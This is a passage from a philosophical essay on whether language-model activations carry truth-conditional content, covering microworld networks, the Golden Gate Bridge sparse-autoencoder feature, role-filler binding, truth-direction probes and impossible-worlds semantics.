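A score of 1 means the output entails *a*, 0 means it makes no difference to *a*, and −1 means it rules *a* out. The average was 0.88, but it was measured on the training sentences, so memorisation could explain it.

Frank and Haselager did test new sentences, using a smaller microworld with two people, Bob and Jilly. The sentences they withheld from training included every one in which Bob is the object of "beats" and every one about playing with the dog inside. On a similar score, where 1 is a perfect output, ten networks averaged 0.28 on withheld sentences about winning and losing, 0.27 on withheld combinations of an activity and a place, and 0.60 on a random sample that could include training sentences. No withheld sentence got a negative score for the complete situation.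 So the networks had learned something that applied to new sentences, but their outputs raised the probability of the right situation only a little over a quarter of the way to its ideal value.

*The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (Brasoveanu and Dotlacil, 2026) extends the 2009 study to newer architectures. The microworld again has 44 atomic propositions, and it includes three games and three toys (Brasoveanu and Dotlacil, 2025, conference slides with the same title). The target vectors have 150 dimensions. The researchers train each network on about 6,500 sentences and then run four tests on it.

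| Test | Example of what training leaves out | Does training include the same truth conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Charlie" together with "soccer" | yes, in other words |
| Sentence | "Charlie beats Heidi" | yes |
| Complex Event | chess played outside | no, only those of each part |
| Basic Event | Charlie playing with the doll | no |

A network might learn only that "Charlie beats Heidi" involves somebody winning and somebody losing. To detect this, the researchers subtract the network's score for competing events, such as Heidi winning, from its score for the event the sentence describes.

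The 2025 version compared four architectures with about 66,000 parameters each: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much it retains from earlier words), and two transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The 2026 study covered 140 trained models across seven architectures, including another gated network called a GRU. It used about 350 test sentences, compared with about 80 in 2009. Networks of similar capacity did about equally well on the easy tests. On Basic Event, the hardest test, the LSTM and GRU did significantly better than the transformers, but the simple recurrent network did not, which suggests that the gates matter. Because these networks are so small, the result is weak evidence about what a large transformer could learn.

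Brasoveanu and Dotlacil also found that most architectures did better on Basic Event when the target included a second vector with information about the people and things involved. In the 2025 version, this vector added 150 dimensions, which didn't count towards the score. Unlike a structured proposition, a bare set of situations doesn't record that Charlie is a constituent of the proposition that Charlie plays with the doll. The extra structure seems to help a network learn the sets here.

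### Fewer units than situations

The 51 atomic propositions in Venhuizen and colleagues' world could combine in 2⁵¹ ways, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The rules of the world exclude many of these, but too many remain for a network to have a unit for each. Venhuizen and colleagues sampled 10,000 states and kept 150 of them. Their algorithm rejects any selection that changes which atomic propositions entail or exclude one another. Of the remaining selections, it keeps the one that best preserves the scores between pairs of propositions. The scores in the final selection had a correlation of 0.91 with the originals.

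We can do the same with the town, keeping three of its four situations. Without w₁, "the bridge is open" would exclude "the tunnel is open". Without w₂, "the bridge is open" would entail "the tunnel is open", and without w₃, the entailment would run the other way. The algorithm would therefore drop w₄, leaving p = (1,1,0) and q = (1,0,1). Their product, (1,0,0), is still correct for "both are open". But "something is open" becomes (1,1,1), the vector of a proposition that can't be false. Each unit still stands for one situation and the arithmetic still works, but the vectors can no longer express every difference in truth conditions.

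The other method blends situations. Frank and Haselager used a self-organising map, a network that groups similar inputs, with 150 cells. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to the representation of a given situation, so no unit corresponds to a single state. A crude version merges w₁ and w₂ into one cell and w₃ and w₄ into another, and averages the values. Then p = (1, 0) and q = (0.5, 0.5). Their product is (0.5, 0), and its average, 0.25, is still the right probability for "p and q". But "the tunnel is closed" now has the same values as "the tunnel is open", (0.5, 0.5). A map with 150 cells has much more capacity to give such propositions different values.

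Another problem would remain even with more cells, because multiplying a fraction by itself changes its value. In the crude code, "q and q" is (0.25, 0.25), which has half the probability of q. Venhuizen and colleagues also allow fractional values, and they need a special rule to make the probability of "q and q" equal that of q.

Blending preserves a good approximation to the probabilities and the logic. In Frank and Vigliocco's 100-dimensional version, the vector for Charlie playing soccer gives a belief value above 0.99 to his playing with the ball, as the rules of the microworld require. But individual units no longer match situations, and a vector is no longer guaranteed to pick out a definite set. Frank and Vigliocco say that a vector rarely corresponds to a neat combination of atomic situations. The designers' code gives exact truth conditions to the vectors they assigned to propositions,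 provided that no two propositions share one. An output that falls between those vectors has truth conditions only approximately.

Fractions also appear without any blending, because the network produces an output after every word. Suppose a sentence starting with "The" is equally likely to continue "bridge is open" or "tunnel is open". Venhuizen and colleagues expect a network with balanced training to output roughly the average of the two sentences' vectors, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). A threshold of 0.4 turns this into the set for "something is open", and a threshold of 0.6 turns it into the set for "both are open". Frank and Vigliocco say the output should ideally represent the disjunction of everything the sentence might still turn out to mean, which favours the lower threshold. But that is a view about what the network should do, and the activations don't determine the threshold, just as the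 toy unit's formula didn't determine its threshold.

### The designers' contribution

One objection is that these outputs have truth conditions only because the designers assigned them. The toy unit could be interpreted as being about loan applicants just as well as dogs. Similarly, (1,1,0,0) would mean "the tunnel is open" if the designers swapped "bridge" and "tunnel" in their list of situations, which isn't part of the network.

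Frank and Vigliocco call their representations analogical, meaning that the relation between a vector's form and its meaning isn't arbitrary. A vector that represents Sophia playing with the ball also represents her being outside, because the ball is only for outdoor use in the microworld. Arbitrary labels lack this property, but it concerns how the vectors relate to one another, and such relations didn't determine which square a direction represented in the Othello case. The designers also wrote the rules that produce these relations. In *Semantic Systematicity in Connectionist Language Production*, Calvillo, Brouwer and Crocker (2021) trained a network to produce sentences from vectors, and it could describe situations it had never seen. They attribute this to the regularities of the microworld behind the vectors.

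The objection doesn't show that the outputs lack content. The map of the Underground owes its content to conventions too, and the purposes of designers and users were one candidate for what fixes the content of the dog unit. But the objection does show that the outputs are no evidence that content can arise without conventions or purposes like these. The 120 hidden units in Venhuizen and colleagues' network are a better comparison for that question, because nobody assigned them to situations or propositions. Together they have to carry enough information to produce the right output, but training didn't require any one of them to match anything we could name. The designers' code doesn't specify their contents, so they raise the same questions as the transit infrastructure feature.

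Language models don't have such a code even for their outputs. In *Getting real about systematicity*, Frank complains that demonstrations like these, including the 2009 model, always use miniature domains that researchers made by hand. For his own comparison, he trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 702,412 sentences from the British National Corpus, since nobody has a list of the situations that ordinary English can describe. Venhuizen and colleagues hope to derive situations from data, such as crowdsourced accounts of how people bake a cake or fix a bicycle.

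The microworld networks show that a pattern of activity can encode a set of possibilities and that simple arithmetic on such patterns can perform logical operations. They give no reason to expect that training a network to predict the next word would produce the same code. But they undermine one argument that it wouldn't, namely that a model can't represent propositions if none of its neurons does. In the town example, the output as a whole represents that the bridge is open, even though no single output unit does.

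## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: a concept or a claim

The output vectors in the microworld had truth conditions because the designers assigned a situation to every coordinate. Nobody assigns anything to the units that a sparse autoencoder finds in a large language model. The best known of these units, which Templeton and colleagues call the Golden Gate Bridge feature, seems to stand for a single object. If it represents the bridge the way a name does, it has content, but that content can't be true or false.

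### The 2024 experiments

The feature is a unit in the largest of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. To check that it didn't just respond to the English name, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features on each sentence. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

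The feature activated more weakly on inputs such as other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. As with the transit infrastructure feature, Claude 3 Opus gave the strong activations high scores for fitting the label and the weak ones lower scores.

Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, when asked about its physical form, Claude usually replied that it had none, but with the feature held high it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." It also brought up the bridge in answer to almost any other question. Later that week, Anthropic released a public demonstration of the altered model.

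### How far the label holds

Researchers have become more careful about such labels in the two and a half years since these experiments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post from soon after the announcement, objects to naming a feature after its strongest activations. It estimates by eye, from Anthropic's graph, that "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and says that the text at a median activation has nothing to do with the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues think very weak activations don't mean much, and point out that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is a good reason to set a high threshold for this feature, but it doesn't determine how high the threshold should be.

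A feature can also be inactive on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using 2,061 features of an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model passages that activate it, had the model write similar ones, and measured how often the feature was active on the new passages. Of the 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Badly written passages don't explain the misses, because people judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. The share of features with such low sensitivity could be higher in the whole autoencoder, since Tian and colleagues had filtered out 79% of the features they sampled, and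 they say that their filter may have favoured simpler ones.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) couldn't examine Claude's internals, so they repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1, a model with public weights. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a feature's greater activity on text containing reasoning is not enough evidence that it represents reasoning.

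*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every description of a feature as a hypothesis. It points out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help steer the model towards a sentiment, or play a part in the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each claim needs a different test. Templeton and colleagues gave good evidence for the first two kinds of claim about the bridge feature. Their steering experiment is weaker evidence for the third, because it set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the range that occurs in ordinary use.

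Even if the feature's label is right for strong activations, it only names a bridge, and a name by itself has no truth conditions.

### Chalmers on concepts and propositions

Chalmers separates *conceptual* interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from *propositional* interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. He counts the work on the bridge feature as an impressive case of conceptual interpretability. He thinks we need propositional interpretability too, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He adds that we need to know whether the system believes the proposition or has it as a goal.

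Possible-worlds semantics makes the objection more exact. On the usual view, the name "Golden Gate Bridge" picks out the same bridge in every possibility where the bridge exists, while the predicate "is in Paris" picks out different things in different possibilities. Together they select the possibilities in which the bridge is in Paris, and adding "not" selects the rest. The name contributes to both selections but doesn't divide the possibilities this way by itself. So by Jackson's criterion, a feature whose whole content is the bridge doesn't represent how things are.

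An autoencoder also couldn't get around this by having a unit for every proposition, which Chalmers says is out of the question. It would need 15,000 units to have one for each of 10,000 landmarks and 5,000 cities. To have one for every claim that one of the landmarks is in one of the cities, it would need 50 million, more than Anthropic's largest autoencoder had, and the denials would take another 50 million. Chalmers does allow that some units may correspond to propositions, perhaps *it is sunny*.

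There are at least three ways to defend the view that the bridge feature has truth-conditional content. The sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is not in Paris" is a useful test for them because it is true, mentions the bridge, and becomes false if "not" is removed. The predictions below are inferred from these defenses and are not experimental results.

### A claim about the passage

Chalmers's thermostat represents that the temperature is *now* 60 degrees. No part of it stands for the present moment or the room, and none needs to, because the thermostat is in the room and responds to the current temperature there. The bridge feature might get the missing part of its content in the same way. It takes a value at each token, so its activity at a token could mean that *this* passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. The possibilities that accord with this content would be centred ones, whose marked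 place is in a text about the bridge.

If the feature's content is that the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature should be active on both "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Paris" and "The Golden Gate Bridge is not in Paris", and its content should be true both times. A strong response to a passage about Alcatraz would be an error. Steering can also produce an error. When somebody asks Claude about its physical form while the feature is forced on, the content is false because the conversation isn't about the bridge. But the content becomes true once Claude starts writing about the bridge, and we could equally describe the activity as an instruction about what to write next.

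This reply needs an explanation of the weak activations. One explanation that Templeton and colleagues offer is that activation strength represents the model's confidence that a concept is present. Another is that the feature responds most strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The first fits the idea of a claim, because confidence is always confidence *that* something is so. The two explanations also make different predictions. A passage about "the famous bridge" in an unnamed city might be about the Golden Gate Bridge, while a guide to the cells on Alcatraz clearly is not. If strength represents confidence, the passage should produce more activity than the guide, which should produce almost none. The weak responses to other San Francisco landmarks count somewhat against the confidence explanation, though they could also come from imperfections in the autoencoder or interference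 between directions, as Templeton and colleagues point out.

A truth-conditional account of the feature also has to specify what inactivity means. If a value of zero means that the passage does *not* concern the bridge, then a miss of the kind Tian and colleagues measured in other features would be a false claim. If zero means nothing, a miss would only be a failure to make a claim. Harding's *correct* intervention might help to decide between these readings. A researcher could find a passage about the bridge on which the feature is inactive, raise its value to a normal level and see whether the model's answers improve. An improvement would show that the inactivity had made the answers worse, which is some reason to treat it as an error.

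I think this reply does give the feature truth conditions, provided later layers use its activity as information about the text around that token. But it would do the same for any feature that responds to a topic, and these truth conditions are not the ones Chalmers was looking for. Given "Don't kill humans", similar features would mean that the passage concerns killing and that it concerns humans, both of which are also true of "Kill humans".

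### Activation as predication

The second reply is that the feature is like a predicate, and its activity applies that predicate to something. A person who looks at an animal and classifies it as a dog has made a judgment that is true or false without using a sentence.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, provide some support for this. They compare the bridge feature to a human concept, and part of the comparison is that concepts can be applied correctly or incorrectly. If the feature can be too, its activity on "the colored bridge in SF" could mean that the bridge described *is* the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a claim about a thing in the world rather than about the passage. Beckmann and Queloz don't go this far. They treat features as concepts and think facts require connections between features.

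The sentence about Paris doesn't distinguish this reply from the previous one, but a sentence that denies an identity does.

| Sentence | "This passage concerns the bridge" | "The thing under discussion is the bridge" | What the sentence itself claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco | true | true | true |
| The Golden Gate Bridge is not in Paris | true | true | true |
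| The Golden Gate Bridge is in Paris | true | true | false |
| The Eiffel Tower is not the Golden Gate Bridge | true | false | true |

The feature is very likely active on the last sentence, since it responds to references to the bridge. If its activity applied the concept to the thing under discussion, it would represent the Eiffel Tower as being the Golden Gate Bridge, which the sentence denies. If its activity instead applied the concept to whatever the words "Golden Gate Bridge" refer to, its content would be true whenever anyone used the name properly, and we would learn nothing about the tower from it.

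Gottlob Frege pointed out that a person can grasp a thought without asserting it. Someone who says "If that's the Golden Gate Bridge, we're lost" uses the concept of the bridge but doesn't apply it to anything. If a feature is active in such cases, its activation alone can't amount to predication.

Other features are better candidates for truth-conditional content. Templeton and colleagues found one that is active on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. It was active on "bar" when the code defined bar to add its inputs, and inactive when the code defined bar to multiply them. When bar called another function, the feature was active only if that function added. The researchers then forced the feature to be active on code in which the function foo multiplied its inputs. When they asked for the result of foo(1, 2), Claude answered 3 instead of 2 and said that foo returns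 the sum of its inputs.

This looks a lot like predication. The feature's activity on a function's name has the content that this function adds, with the name supplying the subject. When the activation is forced, that content is false, and the model's answer and explanation both follow from it. A feature for code errors behaves similarly. When the researchers forced its activation up on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they forced it down on code with a bug, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

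Not every feature with a predicate for a label behaves like this. Chalmers mentions a unit for unsafe code as one that might correspond to a proposition. But Templeton and colleagues say that some of their features respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussions of such vulnerabilities. Since a discussion of insecure code isn't itself insecure code, *security flaws are a topic here* describes the content of such a feature better than *this code has a flaw*. This suggests testing for predication by checking whether a feature stays inactive when the text mentions a property without ascribing it. The bridge feature would probably fail this test. The addition feature passed part of it, because it was inactive on a function that multiplied. A further test would be to add a comment to the code stating that bar does *not* add.

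Even when a feature passes, later layers need other information to determine its subject. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and examined which features made it more likely to predict "sad" than "happy" as the next word. One of the two features with the largest effect was a sadness feature, which was active on "John feels". Because John is the only person in the text, it is easy to read this as *John is sad*. If the text had also been about Mary, who had just won a prize, the feature's activity alone wouldn't determine who was sad.

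### Combinations and the binding problem

Perhaps, then, only a combination of features is true or false. In "The Golden Gate Bridge is not in Paris", one feature would represent the bridge, another Paris, and others the relation and the negation. The bridge feature would have the same sub-propositional content in the false sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Paris". Semanticists treat the parts of a sentence this way, and this view best fits what we know about the feature.

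A list of active features isn't yet a proposition. "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, not Paris" is true and "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Paris, not San Francisco" is false, but they contain the same words, and a list of the concepts in them would be the same.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses a duck and a capybara to illustrate the problem. If a network represents a scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, a duck perched on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck. Researchers call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each animal to its position to tell the two scenes apart.

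Adding vectors works when both features describe the same thing, because their joint content is whatever fits both descriptions. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City. Addition fails when the features describe different things that stand in some relation to each other.

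One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding. If x is the animal on top and y is the animal underneath, the network can compute

r = Ax + By,

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. Take *duck* to be (1, 0) and *capybara* to be (0, 1). Let A copy a vector into the first two of four coordinates, and let B copy it into the last two.

| Scene | Plain sum | Ax + By |
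|---|---|---|
| duck on capybara | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| capybara on duck | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Real networks don't need to keep the roles in separate coordinates like this. If A and B are random rotations of a space with many dimensions, the transformed vectors will be nearly perpendicular to each other, so later layers can recover each animal and its position with little interference.

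This kind of binding would make concepts harder to distinguish from claims. The first of the four coordinates is active only when a duck is on top. Its content could be that a duck is on top of something in the scene described, which is either true or false. An autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably find one duck feature for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features because they are separate vectors for the same concept. They warn that echoes could greatly increase the number of seemingly independent features that an autoencoder finds. So what looks like *the* Golden Gate Bridge feature might be one of several, perhaps one for the bridge as the thing a sentence is about and another for the bridge as a place where something else is. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks work this way.

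A network can also spread a relation over several tokens. Chalmers describes experiments by Feng and colleagues, who found that when a model binds two concepts, such as Greg and Italy, their vectors share values in a special part of the activation space. These shared values act as a tag linking the two concepts. The researchers built probes that find the names and countries in a text, then use the tags to infer that Greg lives in Italy. A tag on its own represents neither Greg nor Italy, and it would be hard to label by looking at the inputs that produce it. If Claude binds the bridge to its location in this way, the proposition about where the bridge is belongs to the whole set of tagged tokens, and no activation at a single token represents it.

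Some connections are in the weights instead, so they wouldn't appear among the active features. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues edited one middle layer of a language model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. But when such an edit is tested in the other direction, with a prompt like "Rome has a tower called", the model doesn't complete it with the Eiffel Tower. The edit seems to have added only a one-way link from the tower to Rome, because we'd expect both directions to change if it had given the model the proposition that the tower is in Rome.

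### Evidence for roles and fillers

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether the activations of current models have this sort of structure. Their hypothesis uses tensor products, a systematic version of the binding above. Each role has a vector *r*, each thing that fills a role has a vector *f*, and the network multiplies every number in *f* by every number in *r* to represent the pair. It then adds up the pairs:

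h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

For "The actor will see the chef", the pairs are actor and subject, see and verb, and chef and object. "The chef will see the actor" has the same three fillers but a different sum. The factored probe for Othello used the same idea when it combined a vector for a square with a vector for "mine" or "yours".

Zhang and McCoy took sentences of this form with 77 occupations and five verbs, so 82 fillers and three roles give as many as 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences. They trained a small encoder to predict a model's activations from the filler-role pairs alone. For three sentence-embedding models, the encoder explained over 90% of the variance. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, it explained over 60% of the variance in the activation at the full stop, where earlier research had found information about the whole sentence. They could also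 construct working probes from the encoder, including ones that read off the subject or the object.

This is good evidence that one activation can carry information about who does what to whom, and so can distinguish sentences with different truth conditions. It's weaker evidence that the models themselves build propositions out of roles and fillers, because Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand, every sentence had the same structure, and up to 40% of the variance in the language models remains unexplained.

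None of their sentences contained "not", so we can't tell from the experiment how a model would represent that the bridge is not in Paris. The simplest extension would add a role for polarity, with "affirmed" and "denied" as its fillers. If that's right, the difference between the activations for "is in Paris" and "is not in Paris" should be the same vector whether the subject is the Golden Gate Bridge or the Eiffel Tower. This would be easy to test, but a single polarity role can't be enough. In "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, not Paris", the denial applies to Paris but not to San Francisco, so the roles need to be nested. Wattenberg and Viégas show that a network could do this in principle by applying its role matrices repeatedly, once for each level of a tree.

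A network that did all this would represent the proposition that the bridge is in Paris, but it might not represent it as true or false. It would need to represent the same proposition whether the sentence came from a guidebook, a novel or someone the context suggests is lying.

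## Directions that separate true statements from false ones

A network that represents the proposition that the bridge is in Paris still needs some way to encode whether it treats that proposition as true. Several groups of researchers think they have found one, which they call a truth direction. It is a direction in activation space with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other.

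### Finding a direction and testing it

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compiled sets of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They gave the statements to three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activation at the end of each statement. They chose this position after an experiment in which they copied activations from a prompt about Toronto being in Canada into one about Chicago being in Canada. The activations at the end of the statement were among those that changed the model's true-or-false answer.

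The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The direction θ is μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation on true statements and μ⁻ is the average on false ones. To classify a new statement, the researcher subtracts the overall average from its activation to get x, then computes σ(θ·x), where the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had two neurons, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for an equal number of false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). A new activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 3), so θ·x is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73. The probe classifies the statement as true because this is above 0.5. The second neuron doesn't affect the result because its entry in θ is 0.

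A direction that separates true from false statements only about cities might track something about geography, so the important test is whether it transfers to other topics. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. Garg later found that a classifier trained only on the wording did about as well as chance on most of these datasets, and that the probes transferred substantially better. But a probe can beat the wording classifier and still be inaccurate. After training on "larger than" statements, the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned to associate a big number at the start with truth. The probe got 7% of them right in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

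Marks and Tegmark also added θ to the model's activations for false translations, subtracted it from those for true ones, and asked the model whether each translation was true. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the translations about equally well. A direction can therefore classify statements well without having much influence on the model's answers.

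### Negation and the number of dimensions

Some early probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did poorly on negated statements. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their tests of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements without "not". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated statements.

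Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, explain part of this failure by examining every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated statements, so they nearly always gave the false ones higher values. These probes may have been tracking whether the two places go together, which makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

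In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth in two dimensions. One direction separates true from false in all statements, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found both. The reversing direction dominated in early layers and the general one in later layers, while at layer 12 the two explained about equal shares of the truth-related variation. Bürger's team had studied layer 12, so their two dimensions may be only an intermediate stage in the computation.

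Other work has found more than two dimensions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. They then trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each classified statements well across the datasets. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked for only one kind of statement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different categories of statement are arranged similarly in fourteen small models, with positive agreement between all 91 pairs.

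Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of perpendicular directions that all affect a model's answers. The combinations of a set's directions with no negative weights form a cone. They sampled directions from each cone and removed them from the model's activations while it answered "Yes" or "No" to factual statements. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this switched 100% of the truthful answers for cones of every dimension from one to five. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 100% for two dimensions but 27.1% for five.

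These cones are weaker evidence about truth than the rates make them seem, because the search rewarded directions for producing "Yes" when added and "No" when removed. A direction that merely favoured the word "Yes" could do that. One could test for this by telling the model to answer "No" to true statements and "Yes" to false ones. Adding a direction that represents truth should then make "No" more likely.

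If several perpendicular directions carry the same information, none of them is *the* truth feature. Each may still have content, just as two copies of a map can both show where the station is. But anyone who claims, based on one direction, that a model represents a statement as false should check that the other directions give the same result.

### What a high value would mean

Suppose a direction reliably separates true statements from false ones, and has a high value on both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". Because these statements are about different things, a high value can represent at most that the current statement is true, rather than a particular proposition such as that Paris is in France. The position in the text where the value occurs determines which statement is the current one.

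This content is a set of centred possibilities, each made up of a world and a statement marked as the current one. In the earlier town example, ignoring the tunnel, the bridge is open in w₁ and closed in w₂.

| Current statement | w₁: bridge open | w₂: bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is open" | accords | does not accord |
| "The bridge is closed" | does not accord | accords |
| "2 + 2 = 4" | accords | accords |

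Four of the six pairs accord with the content. If we fix the statement as "The bridge is open", only w₁ accords, and w₁ is the only world in which the bridge is open. The direction therefore takes its truth conditions from the statement. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) notes that "Snow is white" and "The proposition that snow is white is true" are true in the same worlds, though only the second is about a proposition.

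If the value along the truth direction is high on "The bridge is open" but the bridge is closed, the feature's content is false. Other parts of the activation have to represent which proposition is in question, so the truth direction can't replace features for concepts like the bridge.

### Statements that are true in every possibility

By Jackson's criterion, to represent is to divide the possibilities. But "2 + 2 = 4" is true in both worlds in the table and in every other possible world, so a high value on this statement rules nothing out. Truth directions still separate true from false statements of this kind. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on sums like "37 + 15 = 52", each necessarily true or necessarily false, and it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. The statements about cities are contingent, since cities could have been elsewhere,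 so the network seems to use much the same direction for necessary and contingent truths.

Adding a row for "2 + 2 = 5", which is false in both worlds, solves part of the problem. The content *the current statement is true* includes both pairs with "2 + 2 = 4" and excludes both pairs with "2 + 2 = 5", so it divides the *centred* possibilities. But it divides them by statement, and the network already has the statement as its input. The network still has to compute whether the sum is right, and this can't rule out any possible worlds because the sum is the same in all of them.

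Philosophers have proposed several ways to represent what a thinker learns in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes one, which is to add impossible worlds, or ways things could not have been. Let w₃ be a world in which 2 + 2 is 5. A high value on "2 + 2 = 4" now excludes w₃. We can add another world in which 37 + 15 is 51, so that the two false sums no longer have the same content.

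Mark Jago's version, which lets a thinker rule out obvious impossibilities while leaving subtler ones open, fits the networks rather well. Under one prompt, a probe trained on sums with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", separated correct sums from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, although single sums were much easier. We could say that the network had ruled out w₃ but not the worlds where harder sums have wrong answers.

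However, impossible worlds complicate negation, which the microworld code handled by subtracting each coordinate from 1. Suppose we add to w₁ and w₂ an impossible world where the bridge is both open and closed. "The bridge is open" is then (1, 0, 1), and subtraction gives (0, 1, 0). But "the bridge is closed" should be (0, 1, 1), because it is true in the impossible world too. Critics such as Max Cresswell object that negation just means that the negated sentence is true when the original is false, and that finer-grained contents are incompatible with this.

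Robert Stalnaker keeps the possible-worlds account and treats the ignorance as ignorance about sentences. Someone who doubts that 2 + 2 = 4 hasn't ruled out worlds in which the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" expresses something false, perhaps because people use "4" for five. This account suits a truth direction unusually well, since the direction's content was already about the current statement. But a mathematician can understand every word of an unproved conjecture and still not know whether it is true. Similarly, when a network handles statements with one operation but fails on statements with three, the error probably comes from the calculation rather than from the meaning of "+".

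A third proposal is that propositions have parts. "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" are then different propositions because they involve different numbers, though they are true in the same possible worlds. Networks that bind concepts to roles could represent such propositions, and the truth direction would mark one of them as true. This explains which proposition the network has accepted, but not what the network excludes by accepting it. If we want to keep Jackson's idea that representing excludes something, impossible worlds seem the better solution, though they require a more complicated account of negation.

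Networks might treat impossible statements differently from merely false ones. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases, including a shape that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model had to label each prompt coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and it chose the expected label for 47. A linear probe at layer 18 separated coherent prompts from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79. Classifiers based on length or wording scored at most 0.54.

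Lee also searched a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units for features that favoured one label. One feature was active on 9% of the paradoxes, or about three prompts, and on nothing else. These features are only candidates, because Lee used the same prompts to choose and display them. The study also didn't include plain falsehoods like "The city of Paris is in Australia", and all the coherent prompts were controls written to contrast with the others. So the probe may distinguish coherence from incoherence, but we can't use it to determine whether the network separates impossibility from falsehood.

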